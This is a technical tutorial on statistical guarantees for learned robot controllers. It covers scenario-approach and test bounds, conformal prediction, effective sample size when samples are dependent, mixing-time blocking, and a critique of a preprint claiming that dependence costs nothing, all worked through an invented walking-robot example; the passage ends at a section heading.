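# Guarantees for learned controllers when samples are not independent or the model is wrong

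## What a guarantee from samples says and what it assumes

A control policy is the rule by which a machine turns its measurements into actions. It may be a matrix of gains that an engineer derived from equations, or a neural network trained over millions of steps in a simulator. The policy will meet conditions that nobody can fully list beforehand, such as a heavier load, a weaker motor or a slippery floor. Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with these unknowns, and its classical aim is a policy that works for every value they can take. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, note that finding such a policy is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time as the problem grows.

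Sample-based robust control provides a weaker guarantee. The engineer describes the unknowns by a probability distribution, draws a finite number of cases from it, and designs or tests the policy on those cases only. Each case, called a scenario, is one sampled instance of everything uncertain, including parameters, disturbances, the starting state and the surroundings. A rollout is one complete run of the policy in one scenario. The engineer then uses a theorem to turn the results into a statement about scenarios that were not drawn.

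An engineer has finished training a neural network policy that makes a four-legged robot walk, and now tests it in a simulator. A scenario sets the friction and slope of the ground, the payload, the motor strength, the starting posture and the pushes the robot receives. Each rollout lasts 20 seconds, and the policy fails if the height of the robot's trunk ever leaves a permitted range. The engineer runs 459 rollouts and sees no failures.

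The example is invented, but published studies use similar setups. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) applies a height criterion of this kind to Ant, a simulated legged robot in the MuJoCo physics engine. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) verifies neural policies for a simulated cart-pole and quadrotor at the same levels that 459 clean rollouts support. Researchers do much of this work in simulation because real trials are expensive, and *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) starts from the question of whether a simulator can reduce the number of rollouts needed on the real robot.

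### Violation probability and confidence

The violation probability of a policy is the probability that it breaks its requirement in a newly drawn scenario. It is fixed for a given policy and distribution, but unknown. A finite test can only give an upper bound on it, usually written ε. Even this bound may be wrong, because the sample may be unlucky. For example, a policy that falls on every steep slope passes if none of the drawn scenarios is steep. The confidence parameter β is the allowed probability of such a misleading sample. A certificate is a statement that, under listed assumptions, the violation probability is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − β.

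β describes the procedure: if many teams repeated the whole test with fresh scenarios, at most a share β of them would get a false bound. The Ant experiment follows this logic, repeating a ten-rollout test 1,000 times for each policy. Readers often mistake β for the probability that a particular policy is bad, but calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about the policy. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) takes this Bayesian approach to simulated aircraft landings. In the robot example, the two interpretations give nearly the same result. With a flat prior, the probability after 459 clean rollouts that the violation probability exceeds 1% is 0.99^460, or 0.98%.

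The other number, ε, is the failure rate per scenario, so its practical meaning depends on what a scenario contains. If a walking policy fails in 1% of 20-second stretches, and the stretches are independent, it gets through an hour (180 stretches) without a failure only about one time in six. For the same reason, it matters when a rollout ends. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) tests learned controllers and counts a run as successful if no safety cost occurs before the first goal or within 500 steps. The paper makes no claim about later states.

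### The test bound for a finished policy

Let V be the violation probability and N the number of rollouts. If the engineer draws every scenario from the same distribution, each rollout is clean with probability 1 − V. If the scenarios are also independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities for the others, these probabilities multiply, and all N rollouts are clean with probability (1 − V)^N. The argument requires *independence* for this multiplication.

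Now suppose that the policy is worse than the engineer wants to accept, so that V is greater than ε. It then passes with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer therefore chooses N such that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or equivalently N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

A bad policy now passes with probability at most β. For ε = β = 1%, the smallest sufficient number of samples is 459, since 0.99^459 = 0.00992 while 0.99^458 = 0.01002.

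So far the result concerns new scenarios drawn from the engineer's sampling distribution and run in the engineer's simulator. Two assumptions extend it to the real robot. The first is that the robot meets scenarios with the same probabilities with which the engineer drew them. If so, the violation probability in the field equals the one in the test. The assumption of *identical distribution* therefore has to cover future cases as well as the sampled ones. The second is that the simulator matches the real system for some value of its parameters, in which case the model class is *well-specified*. This is needed because a simulated rollout is evidence about the real robot only if the robot would behave the same way in that scenario.

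*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) derives the same sample count for black-box controllers, which the tester can run but not inspect. The count does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network. A policy with a million weights needs the same 459 rollouts as one with two gains, if it was fixed before the test began.

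The more trials a controller completes without a failure, the tighter the bound on its failure probability ε. Jiang and Yang compare 10 successes in 10 landings with 200 in 200. The observed success rate is one in both cases, but at β = 1% the test bound gives ε = 36.9% for the first and 2.3% for the second. For 95% confidence, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb ε ≈ 3/N, along with the exact values of 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Published robot tests have used the same arithmetic. In *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a quadruped keeps its safety measure positive in all 50 sampled trials, which supports a success probability of at least 90% with 99.5% confidence. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses 600 sampled comparisons to bound a simulator's error, and the bound covers 99.5% of cases with 95% confidence.

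Lowering β requires relatively few extra rollouts, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/β. At ε = 1%, lowering β from 1% to one in ten billion raises the number of rollouts from 459 to 2,292. Keeping β at 1% and lowering ε tenfold, to 0.1%, raises it from 459 to 4,603.

A policy can still be certified if some rollouts fail. For a fixed policy, *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) defines the upper bound as the largest failure probability at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would still have probability β. One failure in 459 rollouts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.44%. Certifying 1% while allowing one failure requires planning 662 rollouts from the start. This exact calculation is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses that interval for black-box policies because, when the failure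 probability is close to zero, intervals from the common approximations contain the true value less often than they claim. With no failures, the textbook normal approximation gives an interval containing only zero, which would mean that the policy never fails, however few rollouts were run.

### The design bound of the scenario approach

An engineer can also use the scenarios earlier, to choose the policy. In the scenario approach the engineer draws N scenarios and solves an optimization problem: find the decision variables, for example controller gains, that minimize a cost while meeting the requirement in every drawn scenario. The main theorem covers convex programs. In these, any mixture of two acceptable choices is itself acceptable, and the cost has no separate valleys in which a solver could get stuck. For a convex program with d decision variables, Campi and colleagues state that

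N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

scenarios are enough for the solution to have a violation probability of at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − β. Take d = 10, ε = 5% and β = one in a million. The logarithm is 13.8, the bracket 23.8, and multiplication by 40 gives 952.6, hence N = 953.

Their worked example is a compensator that cancels a measured disturbance in a system with four uncertain coefficients. The three decision variables are two gains and an upper limit on the output variance. With ε = 1% and β = 10^−10, the formula gives 5,206 scenarios. A standard solver returned a compensator with a variance limit of 1.16, valid for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. A compensator tuned to the nominal coefficients did better on the nominal system but exceeded the limit on others.

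At ε = 5% and β = one in a million, testing a finished policy takes only 270 rollouts, all without failure. Designing a policy from samples takes more, because the policy depends on them. The optimizer picks a policy that passes every sampled scenario, so the absence of failures among them is no evidence that the policy will pass new ones. The derivation of the test bound assumed that V was fixed before the first draw. Here V changes with the sample, so (1 − V)^N is no longer the probability of seeing no failures.

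Convexity repairs the argument. The solution of a convex program with d variables rests on at most d of the scenarios, the support constraints, and stays the same if the engineer deletes all the others. The other N − d scenarios then work much like a test set. Pick any d scenarios in advance: the policy they determine is fixed with respect to the rest, and if its violation probability exceeds ε, it passes the rest with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N − d). Since nobody knows in advance which d scenarios will matter, the argument must add up this probability over every possible choice of d out of N. At the levels above, such a rough count leads to about 1,400 scenarios. The exact theorem that Campi and colleagues build on is much sharper. It requires

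Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, with the sum running from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of N. The condition holds from N = 643 onwards. The explicit formula with 2/ε is a convenient simplification that overshoots. For d = 1 the sum has the single term (1 − ε)^N, which is the test bound again, and Akella and colleagues obtain it in this way, with the worst score in the test as the only decision variable.

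| Levels | Test of a finished policy | Design with d = 10, exact sum | Design with d = 10, explicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5%, β = 10^−6 | 270 | 643 | 953 |
| ε = 1%, β = 1% | 459 | 1,874 | 2,922 |

This theorem does not cover the walking robot's policy, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. Designing a linear controller can also be non-convex. In *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach*, Scampicchio, Aravkin and Pillonetto (2020) design a linear feedback controller, and their problem is no longer convex when they require a stable closed loop. No limit on the number of support constraints is then known in advance, so the design bound does not apply.

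Campi, Garatti and Ramponi give a bound for such cases in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, but the engineer can compute it only after the design. The bound depends on how many of the scenarios are enough to reproduce the same solution, and it is tighter when fewer are needed. With 1,000 scenarios and β = one in a million, a solution that six scenarios reproduce has a violation probability of at most 5.4%, and one that needs eleven has at most 7.7%. Their basic algorithm for finding such a subset solves the design problem again up to N times with scenarios left out, which is hardly practical for a network that takes days to train. Running the finished policy on 1,000 fresh rollouts without a violation gives a bound of 1.4% at the same β. A separate test is therefore usually simpler for learned policies and gives a stronger guarantee.

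### Keeping test data apart from design data

The test bound holds for scenarios that had no influence on the policy. Jiang and Yang explicitly separate learning from evaluation, which starts once the policy is complete. *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes* (2021) does the same with a controller designed by sampling, validating it on samples that were not used in the synthesis.

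In practice the leaks are less obvious than training on the test set. The smoothing paper mentioned above used a pilot of 16 random seeds to define success. Because the pilot runs had shaped that definition, they could no longer serve as evidence, so the paper specified 256 further seeds before the evaluation. It afterwards checked that none of these appeared in an earlier test group or among the 36 seeds of the development phase.

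Choosing among candidates also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the robot's engineer trains twenty policies, runs them all on the same 459 scenarios, and keeps one that shows no failure. Each bad policy passes with a probability of up to 0.99%, so the chance that at least one passes can approach 20%. The engineer can either divide β by the number of candidates, which at ε = 1% raises the requirement to 757 rollouts each, or run a fresh test on the chosen policy alone. The same problem arises after a repair, because once the engineer has corrected a policy for a fall in rollout 300, the old scenarios have become design data.

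Checking a growing record repeatedly also lowers the confidence of the final claim. An engineer who sees one failure in 459 rollouts, continues to 662 and then claims a failure rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence has given the policy two chances to pass. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) checks its test condition each time a new batch of trajectories arrives, so it uses a bound that is valid at the stopping time, the random moment when the test ends. The paper adds that false approvals are no more common than false bounds, since a false bound does no harm when the policy is refused anyway.

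### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee by ranking scores. The engineer scores each of m calibration rollouts, with higher scores for worse runs, and sorts the scores. The score could be the trunk's largest deviation from its proper height, for instance. The threshold is the score at rank (1 − δ)(m + 1), rounded up, and a new rollout exceeds it with probability at most δ. With m = 459 and δ = 1%, the rank is 456, so the threshold is the fourth-largest score. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) verifies a cart-pole with a learned controller by this method. The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that they are as probable in one order as in any other. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores from a robot whose motors wear out during the test are not.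 In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) prove that the ranking is a scenario program in which the threshold is the only decision variable and the engineer discards the highest scores. In the basic conformal form, δ bounds the violation probability averaged over all possible calibration sets, whereas a certificate bounds it for the set at hand and may fail with probability at most β over the draw of that set. If the threshold is the largest of 459 scores, a new rollout exceeds it with an average probability of at most 1/460, or 0.22%, while the certificate from the same data gives a bound of 1% with 99% confidence.

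### What "distribution-free" leaves in place

Researchers commonly call these bounds distribution-free. The term is correct in the narrow sense that the bounds hold whatever shape the distribution has, and the engineer need not know that shape, but all three assumptions are still required. Akella and colleagues checked this on uniform, normal and chi-squared variables with 5,000 samples each. All 360 of their computed bounds held, but every sample was an independent draw from a single distribution. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, likewise assume no knowledge of the distribution but take the scenarios to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

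In a simulator, the engineer can make scenarios independent by drawing each one with new random numbers. If a script resets the random seed to the same value before every run, 459 runs repeat one scenario and count as one rollout, and one clean rollout supports only ε = 99% at β = 1%. On hardware, the dependence is usually partial. *Physical AI* lists shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes. N should then be the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information.

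Drawing samples independently from a running controller's data is not enough to guarantee how the plant will behave. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) build scenarios by sampling uniformly and independently from a buffer of the controller's own past prediction errors. They call the resulting guarantee distribution-free. For the guarantee to apply to the plant, however, the errors in the buffer must also represent future errors, and errors that a control loop produced one after another may well depend on each other.

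Whether situations in testing and in use follow the same distribution depends partly on what the engineer chose to sample. Akella and colleagues draw starting states and parameters uniformly, so their bound limits violations to a share of the volume of possible states and parameters. Campi and colleagues point out in their 2009 tutorial that the probability sometimes measures how likely situations are and sometimes only how much weight the designer gives them. In the second case, ε is not the failure rate in operation. Suppose the robot's engineer drew slopes uniformly between 0 and 10 degrees, and the robot falls on slopes above 9.9 degrees. Its violation probability in the test is 1%, but on a site where every path is steeper than 9.9 degrees, it falls every time. The 459 rollouts may not reveal this, even if they are all correct and independent. Designers who expect such differences can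 ask for a policy whose guarantee holds for every distribution in an ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions around the sampled one.

Of the three assumptions, well-specification is the hardest to check from the test alone. In *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines*, Zhang, Mattsson and Zachariah (2024) estimate a model from noisy data, surround it with an uncertainty set, and draw their scenarios from that set. They prove that the new controller is at least as good as the old one if the true system lies in the set. Their theory assumes that a finite impulse response model, which describes the output as a weighted sum of recent inputs, can represent the true system. Their numerical examples use systems that such a model can only approximate. The results are good, but the proof does not cover those systems. The same problem arises for the walking robot if the simulator treats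 the ground as rigid and the robot walks on sand, because no setting of friction, slope or payload reproduces a sinking foot. The model is then misspecified, and ten times as many rollouts would tighten the bound only for a robot on rigid ground.

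## Counting how many independent samples the data are worth

The walking robot's 459 clean rollouts support a bound of 1% only if each is an independent draw. Suppose generating terrain in the simulator is slow, so the engineer drew only 51 terrains and started the robot from nine random postures on each. Whether the policy can handle a terrain's slope affects all nine rollouts there, so they will probably either all pass or include several falls. The 459 rollouts are therefore worth fewer than 459 independent ones, and the bound should use that smaller number, called the effective sample size.

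### Finding the independent unit

A practical way to find the unit is to list every random factor the guarantee is meant to cover and note how often the test redrew each one. Data that share a draw of any factor belong in the same group, and the number of separate groups is the number of independent samples. For the robot, the posture changes with every rollout but the terrain changes only every nine rollouts, so the unit is the terrain.

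The number of independent samples depends on what the engineer wants to claim. If the robot will only walk on those 51 terrains, the terrain is no longer random, and the 459 independent starts support the 1% bound for the average failure rate over them. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots that perform many different tasks, runs ten episodes per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±30 percentage points for a single task with a success rate near one half. The paper notes that scores over all tasks are much less uncertain, because the effective sample size grows with the number of tasks. This is correct for the average over the benchmark's own tasks, but for a claim about tasks outside it, each task counts as one sample, however many episodes it has.

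**Overlapping windows.** Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tests neural networks that predict the motion of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The data are a single file of 10,000 rows. The file has no episode markers, but at ten rows every joint speed and command is exactly zero. Singh identified these rows as resets, which gives ten episodes of 20 seconds. The long-range test uses windows of 400 rows. Each episode contains about 600 such windows if they can overlap, but only two if they can't, so Singh counts the two episodes of the main test set as four trajectories. Four paired differences have only 16 possible sign patterns, so an exact test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 1/8. Singh therefore treats no comparison of that size as resolved.

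Counting the wrong unit as an independent sample can make confidence intervals too narrow. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), apparently an earlier report from the same project, evaluates models from several training seeds on the same trajectories. Resampling each pair of seed and trajectory separately, instead of whole trajectories, narrows the confidence intervals by a factor of 1.42 on average and changes one of 16 verdicts. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this is roughly like counting every sample twice.

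**Jobs without a reset.** *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from the company Holiday Robotics, simulates factory work in which a robot does one job after another without the scene being reset. A badly placed part can spoil the next job too, so the paper says that treating jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty. It recommends using the run as the unit of analysis, so a run of a hundred jobs counts as one sample. It also warns that statistical corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few runs. The benchmark has not yet been used to compare policies, so the number of runs a comparison needs is still unknown.

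**Shared conditions on hardware.** Lighting and motor temperature drift during a day of real trials. *Mulligan* (2026) runs every policy from the same placement of objects before changing the placement, using anonymous labels whose order changes each time. The drift then affects all policies about equally, so the comparison is fair. But trials in one session still share an operator and setup, so an engineer who needs a failure rate that holds across days and operators should count sessions as the independent samples.

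A new random seed may create new scenarios or repeat old ones. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, runs ten seeds of 30 episodes each on every task from the simulation benchmark Robomimic, and resamples the 300 outcomes individually. This is sound if every episode starts from a fresh draw, but it would understate the uncertainty if the seed fixed something that all 30 episodes share. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs 2,000 episodes for each of three seeds, and all three use the same files of initial states. The repetitions show how much the results vary with the randomness of the policy and simulator, but they add no new initial states. A claim about new initial states therefore rests on at most 2,000 independent samples, not 6,000.

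*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) assumes that trials are independent only when the robot, seed and task are fixed. If each trial then succeeds with probability p, the success rate measured over J repetitions has variance p(1 − p)/J. More repetitions bring this variance towards zero, but they don't reduce the differences between tasks or between seeds.

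Dependence is particularly harmful in tests that can stop early. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies using a running measure of evidence. It starts at 1, and each trial multiplies it by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1. At an error level of 5%, the test declares the new policy better once the evidence reaches 20. Suppose five successive trials are copies of one scenario in which r₁ − r₀ = 1. With ξ = 1, the evidence doubles five times, to 32, and the test stops based on a single scenario. The paper lists the method's reliance on i.i.d. data as a limitation.

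### Fifty-one terrains with nine starts each

The safe way to treat the robot's data is to count terrains. Call a terrain clean if the robot passes from all nine starts. The 51 terrains are independent, so the test bound applies with N = 51:

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/51) = 8.6%.

Strictly, this bounds the probability that a new terrain causes at least one fall in nine starts. A fall in a single start is no more likely than at least one fall in nine, so the violation probability is also at most 8.6%. The bound holds however the nine outcomes on a terrain are related. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026), a statistics paper from outside robotics, also allows any dependence within a group and uses the number of independent groups as the sample size.

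No better bound is possible without further information, because a policy that falls from every start on 8.6% of terrains, and never on the others, has a 1% chance of passing the whole test. The eight extra starts per terrain don't make this policy any more likely to fail.

Most policies will not behave in such an all-or-nothing way, and the design effect tries to give credit for that. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two rollouts on the same terrain. If r = 0, the terrain makes no difference, and if r = 1, all rollouts on a terrain pass or fail together. With m starts per terrain, the number of failures on a terrain has the variance

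mV(1 − V) + m(m − 1)rV(1 − V) = mV(1 − V) · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The term mV(1 − V) is the variance for independent rollouts, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of rollouts contribute the rest. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance with independent data. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size. With nine starts and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (9 − 1) · 0.5 = 5, so the 459 rollouts are worth about 92 independent ones.

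| Correlation r between starts on one terrain | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound at β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 459 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 255 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 92 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 51 | 8.6% |

The 4.9% bound is approximate. The design effect makes the variances equal, but a bound from a test without failures rests on the probability of seeing none, which also depends on how the failures are spread over the terrains. With r = 0.5, the exact bound is 4.5% if the policy is safe on most terrains and falls from about half of the starts on the rest. It is 1.8% if the policy falls from every start on a few terrains and has a small, equal failure rate on all others. These two patterns are the extremes, so the approximation is conservative here, provided that r really is 0.5.

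The engineer cannot confirm that value from the test, because a test with no failures is compatible with every r from 0 to 1. Estimating r means checking whether failures cluster on particular terrains, and here there were none. Since all 459 outcomes are equal, their sample variance is zero, and the formula for the correlation becomes zero divided by zero.

The engineer could take r from an earlier version of the policy that did fail, but this assumes that the new version fails in the same pattern. The engineer could also measure how strongly a continuous score, such as the lowest height of the trunk, varies with the terrain. But that gives the correlation of ordinary scores, and rare falls may cluster differently. A certificate that uses r = 0.5 should therefore list that value among its assumptions. If nothing supports a smaller value, the defensible choice is r = 1, which counts each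 terrain as one sample.

In a simulator, the better solution is usually to use a new terrain for every rollout, which brings the bound back to 1% with the same 459 runs. If making that many terrains is impractical, the engineer should at least draw new starting postures for each terrain. Suppose the engineer instead uses the same nine postures on all 51 terrains. If the policy's falls depend on posture alone, the test has tried only nine separate cases, and nine cases without a fall support a bound of 40%. The terrains are also no longer independent trials, because they all share the same postures.

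### Cutting one long run into blocks

Sometimes there are no groups to count. Suppose a robot walks for two hours and 33 minutes without a reset while ground, load and pushes change around it, and the engineer cuts the log into 459 stretches of 20 seconds. Each stretch begins in the state where the previous one ended, so in principle it depends on all earlier ones. Blocking is the standard way to get a guarantee from such data. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (Lauer, 2023) traces the technical arguments back to a 1994 paper by Yu.

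1. Choose a block length a and cut the N stretches into 2μ blocks of a stretches each, so that N = 2aμ.
2. Keep every other block. This leaves μ blocks, with a gap of a stretches between one and the next.
3. Treat the kept blocks as independent. Each of them contains a failure with a probability of at least V. If V is greater than ε, all μ blocks are clean with a probability below (1 − ε)^μ.
4. Add the mixing error, since the blocks are only nearly independent. Let κ(a) measure how much knowledge of the past still changes the probabilities of events that begin after a gap of a stretches. Replacing the real blocks by independent ones changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)κ(a), a cost of κ(a) for each gap.

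The bound therefore holds if

(1 − ε)^μ + (μ − 1)κ(a) ≤ β.

The argument also requires a stationary process, in which every stretch follows the same distribution. If the motors wear out during data collection, blocking does not help.

A longer gap makes κ(a) smaller but leaves fewer blocks. How quickly κ(a) falls depends on the mixing time. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, define it for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The mixing time is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value. By a standard result, this difference is at most 2^(−k) after k mixing times.

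If the robot's mixing time is 20 seconds, or one stretch, then with a = 12 the mixing error per gap is at most 1/4,096, and 19 blocks remain. The 18 gaps use up 0.44 percentage points of the allowed 1%, leaving 0.56 points for (1 − ε)^19, which gives ε = 23.9%. For a fixed policy, the engineer can do somewhat better by keeping single stretches instead of whole blocks, because only the gaps reduce the dependence. Keeping one stretch and skipping the next 13 leaves 33 stretches and gives a bound of 14.3%. Both bounds are far above the 1% that 459 independent rollouts would give.

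As a rule of thumb, N dependent samples are worth about N divided by the mixing time. Hsu and colleagues give the intuition that a later draw behaves as if it were independent of the present one only after a wait proportional to the mixing time. A process with twice the mixing time therefore gives half as many useful samples. The certificate needs more samples than the rule suggests, because the total error over all gaps must stay below β. Each gap must therefore last about log₂(μ/β) mixing times, which is 11 in the example, and this further divides the number of usable samples by the same factor.

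Lauer quotes a more general bound, by Mohri and Rostamizadeh, which covers the choice of a model from a whole class. It subtracts 4(μ − 1)κ(a) from the confidence parameter β, so it gives no result when β is smaller than that amount. Lauer objects that this rules out the very high confidence common in scenario optimization, where β is around one in a billion. Such a small β is a problem for the robot's log even with the simpler formula, because it requires a gap of 33 stretches, which leaves six blocks and a bound of 97%.

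### Estimating the mixing time from a single path

The example assumed a mixing time of 20 seconds, but mixing times are hard to measure. Hsu and colleagues gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single path, with no prior knowledge of the process. Their procedure estimates the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the chain forgets its starting state faster. The relaxation time is one divided by the gap. The mixing time lies between (relaxation time − 1) · ln 2 and relaxation time · ln(4/π), where π is the long-run share of time that the chain spends in its rarest state. The width of the confidence interval shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the path length.

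The same paper proves that short paths are not enough for any method. Suppose there are only two states, and the rarer one may take up as little as a share p of the time. Then for any path length up to 1/(4p) steps, there is a chain on which the estimated gap is wrong by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. For p = 0.1%, that limit is 250 steps. A path this short may never reach the rare state, and then it gives no information about how long the process stays there. For example, if the robot can get stuck in a rare kind of mud, a log without any of that mud will make the mixing time look too short. With d states, the average number of visits per state must in some cases be about log(d) multiplied by the relaxation time.

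The method also requires a chain with finitely many states, whereas a robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous. The chain must be reversible too, which means that a recording played backwards would be statistically indistinguishable from the original. The motion of a robot that walks forwards and loses energy to friction is not reversible. Hsu and colleagues discuss an extension to non-reversible chains, but its interval shrinks only with the 2d-th root of the path length, where d is the number of states. With ten states, halving the interval takes about a million times as much data.

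The mixing time is much easier to estimate if the engineer can reset the robot, start it many times from chosen states, and observe how quickly the effect of the starting state disappears. But an engineer who can reset the robot to fresh random conditions can also collect independent rollouts, and then no longer needs the mixing time for the certificate.

### The claim that dependence costs nothing

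Lauer claims in a preprint that standard bounds from learning theory hold for dependent data in exactly the same form as for independent data, with no mixing condition and no reduced sample size, and applies the result to scenario programs. If the claim were true, the engineer could use all 459 stretches of the long run. For one fixed policy without observed failures, Lauer's bound for stationary sequences becomes 4 ln(4/β)/N, or 5.2% at β = 1%.

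A simple example contradicts the claim. If we draw one scenario and copy it N times, the copies form a stationary sequence because they all have the same distribution, and the theorem allows any dependence between them. Suppose the policy fails in half of all scenarios. With probability 50%, it succeeds in the drawn scenario and therefore in all N rollouts, so the observed failure rate is zero although the true rate is 50%. According to the theorem, the probability of this should be at most 1% once N reaches 459, but it is 50% for every N.

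The theorem on scenario programs needs a slightly different example, because it assumes that the optimizer finds an acceptable choice for every possible sample. Suppose the robot can either walk or lie still. Walking scores better on the objective but leads to a fall in half of all scenarios, while lying still scores worse but is always safe. As before, the copied scenario is harmless with probability one half. The optimizer then chooses walking, which has a violation probability of 50%. The theorem's formula contains the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a set of choices is, which equals 1 here. For ε = β = 1%, the formula gives a requirement of 7,143 scenarios, but 7,143 copies of one scenario provide only one independent sample.

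The error is in the proof of the basic classification bound. The proof compares the real sample with a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample whose members are independent of each other and of the real data. For each position i, it subtracts the real outcome from the ghost outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. It then multiplies each difference by its own random sign. This is claimed to leave the distribution of the average unchanged because each difference is symmetric, or as likely to be +1 as −1.

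Multiplying the differences by independent random signs leaves the distribution of their average unchanged only if the differences are *jointly* symmetric, not just symmetric one at a time. Joint symmetry means that flipping the signs of some of them does not change their joint probabilities. The copied scenario lacks this property, which independent data have. If the scenario is harmless, every real outcome is 0, no difference is negative, and the average is close to +1/2. If it causes a fall, the average is close to −1/2. With random signs, the positive and negative terms cancel, and the average is close to zero in both cases. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms strays from its mean. The inequality is correct for the average with random signs, but that is no longer the quantity in the theorem.

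The preprint's other bounds, which use a measure called Rademacher complexity, rely on a separate inequality for dependent variables, which the copied scenario also contradicts. The inequality limits how much an average can vary if changing one sample alone changes it by at most 1/N. Its proof replaces sample i with another value and treats the later samples as if they no longer depended on the original one, although in a dependent sequence they do. Once the first copy is known, all the others are known, and the expected average changes by 1/2 instead of 1/N.

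A weaker guarantee holds for any dependence between stretches. Before each stretch, the policy has some probability of failing in it, given everything so far. For a fixed policy, an inequality by van de Geer, reproduced in Lauer's appendix, limits how far the average of these conditional probabilities can exceed the observed failure rate. With 459 clean stretches and β = 1%, the average is at most 7.1%. This bound holds for the copied scenario but is of little use there, because the conditional probability after the first rollout is either zero or one, and the bound doesn't cover scenarios that the test did not draw. For the long walk, the 7.1% applies to the conditions the robot went through in those two and a half hours, and another walk on other ground may have a higher failure rate.

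## Fitting a model to one long trajectory

The walking robot's certificate depends on its simulator, and engineers often build part of a simulator from data recorded on the real machine. Suppose the engineer uses the uninterrupted walk of two hours and 33 minutes from the previous section. At 50 measurements per second, the log contains 459,000 transitions, each consisting of a state and the next state. If the model class contains the real system, these transitions can be nearly as useful for fitting a model as 459,000 independent ones. For estimating a failure rate, they are only about as useful as 459 independent ones if the mixing time is 20 seconds, or 1,000 measurements. This estimate comes from the rule of thumb of dividing the number of samples by the mixing time.

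### Why transitions depend on one another

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the present state x and the control input u:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t,

where f is the unknown function and w_t is the noise, meaning everything that f does not explain. The output of one training example is the input of the next, so examples from a single run cannot be independent.

An early remedy was to restart the system. *Learning from many trajectories* (Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) describes an analysis by Dean and colleagues that uses only the last transition from each of m separate runs. These m transitions are independent, so standard theory applies, even to unstable systems. But if the engineer restarts the robot every 20 seconds, this analysis uses 459 transitions and discards 458,541.

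### Noise that the past cannot predict

The noise is a martingale difference sequence if its mean at every step is zero, given the past and the present state and input. The noise terms need not be independent. For example, they may be larger when the robot walks fast, as long as their mean is still zero.

A system with one state and one unknown coefficient, x_{t+1} = a·x_t + w_t, shows why this property helps. Least squares chooses the coefficient that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. Its estimation error is

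Σ w_t x_t / Σ x_t².

The variance of the numerator is the sum of E[w_s x_s w_t x_t] over all pairs of times s and t. If s is earlier than t, then w_s, x_s and x_t are known before w_t occurs. Since w_t has mean zero given those values, the term is zero. Only the T terms with s = t remain, as they would with independent inputs.

If the noise has constant variance σ² and the denominator is close to its mean, the estimate has a variance of about σ²/(T·E[x²]). For a stable system in its long-run state, this equals (1 − a²)/T. With a = 0.5 the variance is 0.75/T, and with a = 0.99 it is about 0.02/T. The coefficient is easier to estimate when disturbances decay slowly, because they accumulate into larger states relative to the noise. But slow decay also lengthens the burn-in, the initial period before the denominator settles near its mean.

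### The theorem for general model classes

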